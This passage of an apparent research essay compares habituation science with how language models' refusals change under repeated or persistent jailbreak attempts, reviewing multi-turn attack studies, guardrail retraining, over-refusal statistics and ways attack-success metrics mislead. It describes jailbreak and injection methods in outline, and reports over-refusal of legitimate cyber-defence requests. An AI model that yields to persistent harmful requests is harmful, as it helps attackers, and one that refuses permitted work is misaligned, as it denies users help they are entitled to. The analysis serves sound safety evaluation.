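Rest alone raises the response to 0.51, and the dishabituator raises it to 0.84, so the system passes even with the rested comparison.

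As in the basic model, x need not be a memory. If x were fatigue in the neck muscles, v could be a neck massage between slams. The massage would restore the flinch and produce a textbook dishabituation result, even though the flinch had faded only because the muscles were tired. So the test rules out fatigue only when the different stimulus can't relieve fatigue. A flash of light easily meets that condition, but for an unfamiliar system, the experimenter has to show that the chosen stimulus meets it.

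Adding the specificity test helps because the minimal model would fail it. That model has only one x, so a different stimulus of equal strength that used the same channel would produce an equally weakened response. Smart and colleagues suggest giving each stimulus its own channel with its own x. A system built that way could pass both tests even if each x were a kind of wear that something else repairs.

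A real object behaves much like this. In *Neuromorphic learning with Mott insulator NiO*, Zhang, Mondal and colleagues (2021) heated a thin film of nickel oxide to 200°C and repeatedly exposed it to hydrogen. The gas raises the film's electrical resistance, and they treated the size of the rise as the response. With 15 minutes between exposures, the film responded almost identically each time. When the researchers cut the gap to 45 seconds, the response shrank steadily over seven exposures. They then exposed the film to ozone for 15 seconds, and its next response to hydrogen was about ten times as large as the fresh film's.

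Nickel oxide conducts electricity through "holes", places where an electron is missing. Hydrogen supplies electrons that fill the holes, and ozone adds oxygen that creates new ones. Ozone therefore directly reverses the effect of hydrogen, just as the massage relieved the tired neck. Zhang and colleagues call the film's behaviour learning. That may be right, but the ozone test shows only that ozone could reverse the decline.

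The size of the rebound also matters. In the minimal model, x cannot fall below zero, so clearing it can at most restore the original response. A response ten times the original requires an additional mechanism, and Zhang and colleagues compare such a response to sensitization in sea slugs. If an animal responds more strongly after the dishabituator than it did to the first stimulus, sensitization may likewise be involved. A smaller rebound wouldn't rule out sensitization, since added arousal can also restore only part of a response.

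### When a change of surroundings restores the response

Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, describe a person who no longer notices the ticking of a bedside clock. One night the person gives the bedroom to guests, takes the clock to the sofa and lies awake listening to it. The clock and the person's ears are the same, and only the room has changed. Researchers call this context-specific habituation, where "context" means the physical surroundings, not a language model's text.

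The American psychologist Allan Wagner predicted the effect in the 1970s. *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* (Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues, 2019) simulates a later version of his theory, in which a stimulus produces a weaker response when short-term memory already holds a trace of it. A recent tick can leave such a trace, and the bedroom can bring one to mind once the person associates it with ticking. On the sofa, nothing brings the tick to mind beforehand, so the person responds to it fully. The theory also includes another explanation of dishabituation, in which a distracting stimulus makes the recent trace decay faster.

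The best human evidence that Dissegna and colleagues review comes from a three-day experiment that used neither a new place nor a new stimulus. On the first day, people did a visual task while a distracting object kept appearing on the screen, and it gradually stopped capturing their attention. On the second day, one group did the same task without the distractor and the other group did nothing. On the third day, the distractor captured attention again in the first group, while the second group could still ignore it. Fatigue can't explain this, because the response stayed low in the people who had rested. Wagner's theory can, because a day of the task without the distractor should weaken the association between the task and the distractor.

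The effect is common but not universal. It appears in the escape responses of crabs and of worms with a few hundred nerve cells. Rats that have grown tolerant to morphine in one place lose much of that tolerance in another. But studies have not found the effect in the startle response of rats and mice, or in human skin conductance. In one crab experiment, it appeared when the stimulus came every 171 seconds but not when the stimulus was repeated without a gap.

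A new place can also alarm an animal. In one experiment, rats that had stopped turning towards a flashing light turned towards it again when the researchers moved them somewhere new. This did not happen in rats that had already got used to the new place, so the likely cause was general alertness. Moving can change the stimulus too, since a clock may sound different in a room with different furniture. For these reasons, many researchers now let animals explore the new surroundings before the test.

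This complicates the dishabituation test, because introducing a different stimulus often changes the surroundings too. The experimenters who shook fruit flies carried them to a laboratory shaker and back, while the comparison flies stayed where they were. The move could have contributed to the return of jumping. Fatigue would still not explain the result, because moving a fly does not restore tired muscles, but the shaking would account for less of the recovery. A comparison group carried to a motionless shaker and back would have separated the effect of the move from that of the shaking.

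### What a positive and a negative result permit

A positive result is usually stronger evidence than a negative one. Suppose a researcher initially thinks habituation and fatigue are equally likely, and the chosen dishabituator produces a clear rise in 60% of experiments when the cause is habituation and in 5% when it is fatigue. A rise then increases the probability of habituation from 50% to 92%. The absence of a rise lowers it only to about 30%, because the dishabituator often fails even when habituation is the cause. If the dishabituator worked in 90% of habituation cases, a negative result would lower the probability to about 10%.

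If the experiment has a rested comparison group and a dishabituating stimulus that can't repair tired muscles or dulled senses, an experimenter can infer from a recovered response that the system could still detect the original stimulus and respond to it. The experimenter can also infer that whatever held the response down was reversible. The recovery doesn't establish that the cause was a memory, or that the dishabituating stimulus erased it. To claim that the learning has gone, the experimenter would have to show that responses to other stimuli had not risen too, and that the response did not fall back to its habituated level by itself once any arousal had faded.

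A negative result shows only that this particular stimulus, at this strength, produced no detectable return of the response. The stimulus may even have had two effects that cancelled out. Stahlman suggests that noise both distracts crabs from a predator and sensitizes them, which presumably push the withdrawal response in opposite directions. Before treating a failure as evidence of fatigue, an experimenter should show that the same dishabituator restores a response already known to be habituated, in the same kind of subject, and should state the smallest return the experiment could have detected.

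## Which response is falling, and where could a deployed model store the change?

Suppose an office worker receives the same scam email every week for a year, with small changes in wording. A manager who sees the worker click the link less often over time will conclude that the worker has become more careful, while a manager who sees the worker report the email to IT less often will probably conclude the opposite. Either change could be called habituation, because both are declining responses to a repeated stimulus.

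Jailbreaks raise the same problem. A harmful answer is like the click and a refusal is like the report, so a decline in harmful answers may be learned resistance, while a decline in refusals is normally a loss of protection. Dishabituation, the return of the response, therefore means that the attack works again if the experimenter is counting harmful answers, but that the model has started protecting itself again if the experimenter is counting refusals.

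### When fewer refusals are not a loss

The worker might report fewer emails for innocent reasons. The link may have stopped working, or the worker may have learned to stop reporting genuine newsletters, or may now warn colleagues directly. Each reason has a counterpart in language models.

Each time an attacker rewords a template, the request inside it may become harmless. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation that turned the term for a pesticide into a word for a sunshade, after which the model answered a question about parasols. If such errors become more common later in a series, refusals will fall even though the model would still refuse the original request. Testers can check for this by judging whether each variant still asks for something harmful before they look at any replies.

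Developers may also be correcting unnecessary refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition. The models refused 12.2% of the time, although every request was legitimate. They refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent prompts without them.

Correcting this kind of error can reduce refusals a lot. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a commercial guardrail, a separate filter that screens a model's inputs and outputs. At first it blocked 97.38% of harmful role-play requests, but also 66.87% of harmless ones. After retraining, it blocked 97.70% of the harmful requests and only 1.71% of the harmless. If harmful and harmless requests were equally common, the overall share blocked would have fallen from 82% to 50%. Someone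 who saw only those totals might think the defence was failing.

Finally, pivoted replies, which offer safe help in place of the harmful answer, may replace refusals. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) counts both as safe. It is harder to decide which partial answers are safe. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) scored 14,560 runs of an AI agent that had met hostile instructions in outside material. Two scoring methods gave similar rates of full attack success, 5.6% and 5.3%, but their rates of partial compliance were 2.0% and 7.3%.

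### Refusals and successful attacks do not add up to 100%

A reply can be neither a refusal nor a successful attack, so counting refusals alone doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-6-Luna with 50 requests for ways to make chemicals more harmful, each sent three times without a jailbreak. AI judges found 2.7% of the replies harmful, and a keyword search found explicit refusals in 46.0%, so at least half of the replies were neither. The totals don't show what those replies contained, but incomplete or technically wrong replies can fall outside both categories.

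The researchers then ran the same model inside DrugAgent, software that organises a model's work on drug discovery. Explicit refusals fell to 8.7%, while harmful answers went from four in 150 replies to two, a difference small enough to be chance. This is only weakly reassuring, because technical errors are unlikely to remain a reliable safeguard as models improve, as Lee and colleagues warn. When a model tries to give a harmful answer but gets the chemistry wrong, the failure is closer to effector fatigue than to learned resistance, because the model lacks the ability to succeed.

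In other cases, harmful answers rose as refusals fell, as expected. An attack that adapted to the model's replies succeeded on 2% of requests against GPT-5.5 alone, and the model refused 80%. When the same model ran inside another science agent, ChemToolAgent, the attack succeeded on 60% and the model refused 6%. A fall in refusals is therefore a good reason to check for harmful answers, but it doesn't measure how much harm they do.

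The two outcomes can also occur in the same reply, when a model says it can't help and then partly helps. Zhang, Guan and colleagues sorted responses into five separate groups. In one test, they sent 100 disguised harmful requests to the model Pixtral 12B, with a guardrail in front of it:

| Outcome | Responses |
|---|---|
| The guardrail blocked the request | 28 |
| The model refused and gave no harmful content | 21 |
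| The model refused but also gave harmful content | 14 |
| The model gave harmful content without refusing | 30 |
| Neither | 7 |

Counting the guardrail's blocks, 63 of the 100 responses included a refusal and 44 were harmful, so at least 7 were both. Similar overlap appears in tests of AI agents, which can act as well as write text. Agent Security Bench, a collection of such tests, counts an attack as successful if the agent uses a harmful tool, even if it also refuses. According to *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026), 5 to 28% of the attacks it counts as successful include a refusal. That rule makes sense when using the tool does the damage, such as deleting a file, because refusing doesn't undo it.

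Some studies mistakenly count an attack as successful whenever the reply contains no refusal phrase. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, a family of translation attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time by that definition, but only 2.7% of the time when an AI judge checked whether the reply gave specific, convincing help. The researchers read 50 of the replies, all from one model, and 31 had only translated the request back into English.

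A test for learned resistance should score every reply separately for refusal and for harmful content, and should include harmless requests alongside the attacks. If harmful answers fall while the harmless requests still get good replies, learned resistance is a plausible explanation. The tester then has to find what retained the information.

### Where a change could persist

If the weights and the context are the same on the thousandth attempt as on the first, the chance of a harmful answer is also the same, and the replies can differ only because of random sampling.

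Separate conversations normally meet this condition. OpenAI describes each text generation request to its models as "independent and stateless". Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* explains that a developer's software must resend the whole conversation with each new message. The software can include earlier replies that Claude never wrote. In this standard arrangement, the model's apparent memory of a conversation is text stored outside the model. When a new conversation starts without that text, nothing in the model can have habituated.

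The attack success rate can still change slightly between runs. Zhang, Guan and colleagues repeated ten sets of 100 requests, with the models set to choose the most likely next token each time. The rate typically moved by 2 percentage points between runs, and once by 7. Some of the variation came from the AI judge, which sometimes scored identical replies differently. A drop of a few points can therefore happen without memory.

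A deployed product usually contains more than a model, however, and there are several places where it could keep a trace of earlier attacks:

| Place | What persists | What resets it |
|---|---|---|
| Current context | Earlier attacks and replies in the conversation | A new conversation, or deleting the relevant turns |
| Memory store | Notes or rules that the product carries between conversations | Deleting the entries |
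| Updated weights | The effects of further training on the model | Restoring the earlier version of the model |
| External filter | New filter weights or rules | Restoring the earlier filter |
| Account restrictions | A record of a user's or organisation's violations | A quiet period or a successful appeal, although some blocks are permanent |

**Current context.** Earlier turns can make refusals more or less likely, and in some long conversations safe replies become rarer. Earlier turns can also affect a filter that reads the conversation. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered a filter, or clear the conversation, because otherwise the refusals will continue. A tester who repeats template A in one conversation could therefore see one refusal and then have every later request refused. If a request for a bread recipe also failed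 in that conversation, the change would not be learned resistance, even though it might look like rapid learning.

**Memory store.** The multi-agent framework that counts redirections as safe offers a simple example of a product that can change while its model stays the same. It begins with an empty memory and adds safety rules based on the jailbreak attempts it meets. Its reply at step t is:

y(t) = f(x(t); R(t))

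Here x(t) is the user's prompt, R(t) is the memory at step t, and f is the model, whose weights stay fixed. Template A may succeed at step 1 and fail at step 50 because R has changed. If emptying the memory makes A succeed again, the resistance was stored there. If A still fails, the tester has to look for another cause.

A developer can store the change in **updated weights** by training the model further on recorded attacks and releasing a new version. Starting a new conversation won't undo this change. The response should change suddenly on the release date rather than decline gradually, and it should change for people who have never sent template A as well as those who have sent it a hundred times.

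**External filter.** A company can usually retrain a small filter faster than a large model. Ming and colleagues report that the guardrail they studied could adapt to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours. Each round retrains it from the same base model on all the data kept so far, so the company can undo a bad round completely. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes another guardrail whose weights change as new waves of attacks arrive. An outsider would see only that template A had stopped working, and might attribute the change to the model. Whether the filter also blocks new variants is a separate question.

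You can't tell from the total number of refusals whether the guardrail or the model produced them. Zhang, Guan and colleagues measured one guardrail's share of refusals. It was 0% when requests arrived as images, which the guardrail could not read, and 41 to 45% when it read disguised text as an attacker would send it. The share rose to 99% when the researchers gave the guardrail the plain request behind the disguise, which a real defender would not have. So a change in how attackers send their requests can change the guardrail's share of refusals, even if neither the guardrail nor the model has changed.

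Some products make it easier to tell whether a filter or the model refused. Anthropic's system marks refusals by its filters with a special code, while refusals by the model itself arrive as ordinary text. But according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, developers can have another model answer when a filter declines a request, and for about an hour afterwards, messages in that conversation usually go straight to the second model. If template A fails during that hour and works again afterwards, the result will look like spontaneous recovery, even though the tester has compared two different models. Inspect, testing software from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), records which model answered.

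**Account restrictions** can imitate habituation. *Our Approach to User Safety* says that Anthropic may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly break its rules, then remove them after a period with few or no violations. If an attacker kept using template A, it would work less often, and after a month's pause it might work again. That meets both of Smart and colleagues' basic conditions for habituation, a decline and a spontaneous recovery, but the change is stored with the account rather than in the model. An authorised tester could check for this by sending the same template from an account with no history.

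Other restrictions last longer. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, organisations that repeatedly send high-risk requests to GPT-5 receive errors and warning emails, then lose access if the requests continue, usually after seven days. Developers can attach an identifier to each user so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole organisation, but OpenAI cannot currently unblock an identifier. Anthropic lets banned users appeal. Its *System trust reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversed bans for the first half of 2026.

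### Misleading curves

A graph can suggest that a model is wearing down or learning when nothing in the product has changed. The simplest case comes from counting whether an attack has ever worked. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.02 of succeeding, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success is 2% after one attempt, 18% after ten and about 87% after 100. The hundredth attempt is still no more likely to succeed than the first, so this rise is not evidence that repetition weakens the model's resistance.

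*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* shows how large this effect can be. An AI judge found no successes when Llama 2 replied once to each unmodified request, but with 100 replies per request it found at least one success for half of the requests. An informal check by hand put that figure at about 42%. A method that counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success put it at 100%, partly because it accepted incoherent replies.

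The formula assumes that p is the same for every request, which is rarely true. If p is 0.04 for half the requests and zero for the rest, the average is still 0.02, but the chance that a randomly chosen request succeeds at least once in 100 attempts is only 49%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines this difference. For any single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, but the average across requests with different values of p can shrink much more slowly.

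The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-Luna alone and inside an agent called STELLA, with three attempts at each harmful request. With one type of prompt, STELLA reduced the average success rate from 26.7% to 22.7% but raised the share of requests that succeeded at least once from 36% to 40%. This can happen when successes are spread over more requests instead of recurring on the same ones.

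A falling curve can arise when the people making the attempts change. Suppose 100 attackers try template A against a model that never changes. Half of them use it skilfully and succeed with probability 0.5 on each attempt, while the other half have no chance. Each attacker stops after succeeding, because they have what they wanted. On average, the first three rounds go like this:

| Round | Skilled attackers left | Unskilled attackers left | Expected successes | Success rate |
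|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25% |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 12.5 | 16.7% |
| 3 | 12.5 | 50 | 6.25 | 10% |

The success rate falls by more than half in three rounds because the skilled attackers have left and the unskilled ones are still trying, but the curve looks like habituation. Bans could produce the same curve if they mainly removed people whose attacks worked.

The same process could produce a false dishabituation. Suppose that, after the third round, news about an unrelated template B attracts 100 new attackers, again half skilled and half unskilled, who also try A. The expected success rate in the fourth round rises from 5.6% to 18%. Template A appears to recover after B is introduced, but only because new skilled attackers have arrived.

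If attackers instead gave up after a failure and carried on after a success, only skilled ones would remain in the second round, and the success rate would jump from 25% to 50%. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) points out that an attacker can also revise a prompt after each failure, while a fixed defence retains nothing from the attempt. In its tests, an automated attack of this kind succeeded 98% of the time with no added defence, and 97.9% and 93.4% of the time against two defences. A success rate that rises over time may therefore reflect better attacks on an unchanged model.

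A change in the mix of traffic can also lower the number of successes per prompt. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) considers a stream of harmful and harmless prompts in which only the harmful ones can count as jailbreaks. If harmful prompts succeed 2% of the time throughout, but fall from 100% to 10% of the stream, successes per prompt fall from 2% to 0.2%.

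These errors are easier to avoid in a planned experiment than in records of public use. The tester can choose the requests, their wording and the number of attempts in advance, and continue testing after a success. If the 100 imaginary attackers had each made three attempts regardless of the results, the expected success rate would have been 25% in every round.

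## Do refusals weaken when a harmful request persists?

In most published tests, language models give more harmful answers the longer a user pursues a harmful aim, but the reason is much less clear. A parent who has refused to buy sweets nine times may give in the tenth time because they are too tired to argue, because the child has found a better argument, or because the child is now asking for "a snack" instead of sweets. Counting refusals is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

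### Fifty-one replies to a persistent user

Salmani and Lewis ran the longest of these tests, on three open-weight models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. They used two harmful requests, one for medical advice that should come from a professional and one for dangerous information about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request. Llama Guard 4, a classifier model, labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

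Salmani and Lewis number the messages by depth. The opening request is at depth 0 and the model's replies are at odd depths, so depth 11 is the sixth reply and depth 101 is the fifty-first.

In the short conversations, the model wrote two alternative replies at each step, and the simulated user wrote two alternative follow-ups to each. This doubling produces 2¹¹ = 2,048 conversations by depth 11. The researchers grew ten such trees for each model and request. Doubling all the way to depth 101 would be impossible, so for the long conversations they sampled 2,500 single paths for each model and request. The share of safe replies fell every time:

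| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | Fifty-first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Between two-thirds and three-quarters of each fall had happened by the sixth reply.

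The samples are smaller than they sound. Ten trees with two opening replies each give only 20 first replies per model and request, so 85% means 17 out of 20. The 2,048 conversations in a tree also share most of their history, and if one opening reply makes a concession, half of them continue from it. Still, 17 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 64 to 95%, and even 64% is far above the 38% that Gemma reached by its sixth reply.

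The simulated user carried on after getting a harmful answer, so the curve can't come from attackers leaving once they succeeded. A general breakdown also doesn't explain it well, because Llama Guard would probably label muddled text as safe, so there should have been more safe replies, not fewer. But Salmani and Lewis did not test harmless requests along the way, so the models may have become worse at other things too.

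### Did the user simply become more harmful?

Salmani and Lewis had Llama Guard label both the simulated user's messages and the model's replies. Many of the user's early messages were unsafe. After depth 30 to 40, the share of safe user messages stayed near or above 50%, while the share of safe replies was lower and fell further near the end. If the model had responded only to the latest message, safer messages should have brought safer replies. The researchers infer that the conversation's history affects the replies, because earlier requests and partial concessions stay in the context.

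The check has limits. A message such as "And after that?" looks harmless on its own but can still serve a harmful aim, as Salmani and Lewis acknowledge. The same model also played both user and assistant, so the user's messages may have become milder because the copy playing the attacker drifted from its role. The results also depend on one classifier, which may judge a late reply more harshly when its input includes the hostile conversation before it. The researchers mention comparing the classifier's labels with and without the earlier turns but give no figures.

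The follow-ups also changed each time. Only the aim persisted, so this was not a repeated stimulus in the sense that habituation researchers use.

*TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 500 scripts of three user messages each. The messages stayed the same whatever the model replied, so the user could not adapt. In the first message, a person with a serious illness asks for guidance on medication and says that they intend to treat themselves. The other two messages ask for the same guidance in different words.

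Unsafe replies rose from 26.4% after the first message to 63.0% after the second, then fell to 53.1% after the third. Of the conversations that began with a safe reply, 61.4% later contained an unsafe one. That share was lowest for Grok 4.3, at 24.4%, and highest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 96.2%. GPT-4o labeled the replies as safe or unsafe, and it agreed with two physicians on 94.3% of the 1,200 replies they checked.

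So safe replies can give way to unsafe ones even when the user does not adapt. The experiment doesn't show that persistence was the cause, because the second message may have been easier to answer than the first. Its wording certainly mattered, since after a safe first reply, a question about what other people do in the same situation drew an unsafe reply 79.9% of the time, compared with 21.5% for a question about obtaining the medicine. Jamil and Schmitt could have tested whether wording explained the change by swapping the order of the wordings. The third replies also fit poorly with a model that wears down steadily, because 495 of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe second reply had a safe third one.

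*SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) fixed the model's side of the history too. Human annotators held 4,053 conversations of 3 to 10 turns with three chatbots, using seven types of attack. The researchers gave these conversations to 19 models and scored the replies each model added. A tested model could read another chatbot's earlier concessions but could not build on concessions of its own.

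Under an attack based on false arguments, safety scores fluctuated for three turns and dropped markedly after the fourth. This suggests that safety can decline without earlier concessions by the model. But the annotators were steering each conversation towards a successful attack, so their later messages were probably more effective. They could also end a conversation once the attack had clearly succeeded or failed, so the scores for late turns come from a different mix of conversations. Most of the 19 models are now old, and the newest include o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

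### Do harmless tasks suffer too?

If a model refuses less but still handles harmless tasks well, the change is probably specific to its refusals. If its work on harmless tasks also collapses, a general breakdown explains both changes.

Evidence is mixed on whether models also get worse over several turns of harmless conversation. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a test of child safety, several models gave worse answers as conversations continued about subjects such as self-harm, health and family. Their answers to harmless questions generally stayed about as good or improved, which counts against a general decline. But *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which performance on ordinary tasks dropped by 39% on average when the instructions arrived over several turns, so an experimenter can't assume that performance on harmless requests will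 hold steady.

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of task as the context grew. They used AgentHarm, a set of tasks that an AI agent carries out with simulated tools, and added up to 200,000 tokens of filler. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. In the main experiment, the filler was random tokens placed after the task description.

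GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks with no filler and about 40% with 200,000 tokens of it. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and refused less as the filler grew, but the paper is inconsistent about the size of the drop. Its abstract gives a final rate of about 10%, while its results section says the rate fell by half.

GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero, so these rates alone don't show that GPT-4.1-nano became safer or Grok 4 Fast more dangerous. An agent that can't complete a harmless task is unlikely to complete a harmful one, and Grok 4 Fast's harmful-task score also dropped severely.

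For GPT-4.1-nano, a rough calculation separates the effect of refusals from that of lost ability. If refused tasks scored zero, the rise in refusals from 5% to 40% would alone have reduced the score on harmful tasks to 60/95, or 63%, of its original level. The score actually fell to about a third, so the score on tasks the model still attempted must have roughly halved (0.33 / 0.63 ≈ 0.53), as it did on harmless tasks. This figure is approximate because refused tasks can earn some credit for completed steps, but it suggests that much of the apparent gain in safety came from lost ability. Hadeliya and colleagues also suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals.

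Of the other two models, GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost only about 10 percentage points on harmless tasks. On harmful tasks with up to 50,000 tokens of filler, it refused slightly less often and scored higher. That is the pattern to expect if refusals weaken by themselves, but the change was small.

These results may overstate the problem when a user persists. Performance declined more slowly when the researchers put the filler before the task, and the latest request in an ordinary conversation also comes last. The task appeared only once in each trial, so the experiment measures the effect of a long context without repetition.

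### When the model has to infer the harmful aim

A user who persists rarely restates the whole request. By the tenth message, the harmful aim may be spread across the conversation, and the model has to work out what a phrase like "the next step" refers to.

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested 15 models on 100 harmful requests that a text either stated outright or left the model to piece together. They counted a reply as safe unless it fully carried out the harmful aim. When the text stated the request, 100% of replies were safe with no filler and 95% with 64,000 tokens of filler. When the models had to infer the request, 55% were safe with no filler and 42% with 64,000 tokens.

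Most of the drop in safe replies therefore occurred without a long context. Having to infer the aim lowered the rate of safe replies by 45 percentage points, and the filler lowered it by another 13. There were exceptions in both directions. Gemini 3 Flash gave safe replies to only 55% of the stated requests in the longest texts, while Qwen3-next-80B became safer on two of the three kinds of inferred request as filler was added.

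Fu and colleagues also included a good control for general breakdown. They gave GPT-OSS-20B harmless aims to piece together in the same way. At 64,000 tokens, the model recovered 95 to 100% of these aims but gave safe replies to only 40 to 53% of the harmful ones, so it could evidently still do the necessary reading and reasoning. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave safe replies 12% of the time at that length when set to reason briefly and 63% when set to reason at length. Longer reasoning reversed at least part of the failure with the same text, so the failure is hard to blame on information the model could no longer access. These results don't settle whether lost attention contributes.

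These findings suggest another reading of Salmani and Lewis's check. The simulated user's messages may have looked safer because the harmful aim had moved into the earlier conversation, where models are worse at refusing it. If so, the change in the request would explain part of the decline, and the model may not have worn down at all.

### Can one refusal make the next more likely?

A refusal also stays in the context, where it could strengthen later refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) cites a study by Singhania and colleagues in which attacks succeeded in 54.7% of conversations overall but in only 6.6% of those that opened with a refusal.

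That comparison can mislead, because the requests a model refuses the first time may be the ones it would refuse anyway. For example, a model with no memory of earlier turns might refuse half of all requests 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. It would refuse a request again about 90% of the time after refusing it once, but only about 10% of the time after answering it. The first reply would predict the second very well without influencing it. An experiment by Wei and colleagues, also cited by Jordan, provides stronger evidence: adding written examples of refusals to the context reduced attack success.

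Jordan's own experiment varied what came before a request. The main set had 60 requests for a negative opinion about a type of institution, such as which airline has the worst safety culture. Nine models were given each request both in a new conversation and after refusing an unrelated, more extreme one. The earlier refusal made five models 12 to 31 percentage points less likely to answer. It made Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 more likely to answer, by 17 and 11 points, and had no clear effect on the other two.

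All nine models were also less likely to give the opinion after answering an ordinary factual question. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the opinion about 30% of the time in a new conversation, but only 0.3% of the time after either a refusal or a factual question. For these questions, some of the apparent effect of refusing in those five models may therefore come from having any earlier exchange.

The results are clearer for requests that Jordan took from public safety tests. A harmless opening question made little difference or slightly increased compliance, while an earlier refusal reduced compliance in all five models with at least 20 requests to compare. This is fairly good evidence that a refusal can make a model less likely to comply with the next request. It isn't yet evidence of learned resistance to jailbreaks, because the requests were mostly harmless or merely controversial, and none was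 an attack the model had already met.

The relationship between the requests also mattered. When the refused request was an extreme version of the same question, Opus 5 gave the opinion more often (65.8% instead of 29.3%), while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it less often (1.7% instead of 24.7%).

Jordan's design resembles a control for sensitization because it presents something different and then the request, without earlier repetition that could have changed the response. Because the effects were large, a rise in refusals after an inserted message would not, on its own, show dishabituation. The same message might have raised refusals in a new conversation.

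### A safeguard that returns after a change of subject

The closest thing to a dishabituation test involves a safeguard other than refusal. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested 17 chatbots with a simulated user who disclosed suicidal thoughts. Nearly every first reply recommended outside help, such as a crisis line. The user then declined each recommendation, up to ten times, unless the chatbot stopped recommending help sooner.

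The average number of times a user declined before the recommendations stopped ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. General breakdown is unlikely to explain the early stops, because the four Claude models rarely repeated the recommendation but still asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply. A chatbot that stops after one "no thanks" may also be doing what the user asked, which is neither habituation nor fatigue.

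Next, the user changed the subject to medieval history. The chatbot recommended outside help again in 1,368 of the 2,550 conversations, or 53.6%. In 698 conversations, it had still been recommending help after the tenth refusal, and those could account for about half of the cases where the response appeared to return after a different stimulus. There was also no comparison group that stayed on the original subject, and the user never repeated the disclosure.

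### Which controls are present

Each study lacks at least one part of the full test:

| Study | Repeats the same request unchanged | Tests harmless tasks too | Inserts something different, then returns to the original request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salmani and Lewis | No, the aim persists but the wording changes | No | No |
| Jamil and Schmitt | No, three wordings of one aim | No | No |
| Cao and colleagues | No, the attack develops over the conversation | No | No |
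| Hadeliya and colleagues | No, one request per trial | Yes | No, the filler does not follow a repeated request |
| Fu and colleagues | No, one request per trial | Yes, for some models | No |
| Jordan | No, one target request per trial | Many of the requests are themselves harmless | Partly, something different comes first but the request has not appeared before |
| Nepal and colleagues | No, the user declines help in varied words | No | Partly, the subject changes but the disclosure does not return |

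Salmani and Lewis did not repeat their opening request at the end, which matters most for the long conversations. If they had repeated it word for word, a refusal would have shown that the model could still recognise and decline it, no matter how many harmful answers it had just given.

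## Is lost attention the cause?

Lost attention probably explains some safety failures in long inputs, but it is a poor general explanation for why models refuse less. The best evidence comes from safety filters, which miss harmful passages more often when harmless text surrounds them. Several experiments on chat models suggest instead that the model still registers a request as harmful but doesn't refuse it.

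### How added text dilutes a request

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that relies on attention. Before the model produces each new fragment of text, attention sets how much information it takes from each earlier fragment. Every earlier fragment gets a score for its relevance, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

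Here sᵢ is the score of fragment i, aᵢ is its share, and the sum covers every fragment the model can read. Suppose that a harmful request is a single fragment with a score of 3 and that everything else scores 0. Since exp(3) is about 20 and exp(0) is 1, the request counts for 20 times as much as any other fragment. Its share still shrinks as the conversation grows:

| Other fragments in the context | Share of attention on the request |
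|---|---|
| 10 | 67% |
| 100 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 2% |

A real model repeats this calculation in many units, called attention heads, across dozens of layers. A request's share of attention can shrink in one head but not in another. A head's output also depends on the information each fragment carries, so a fragment's share alone doesn't determine its influence.

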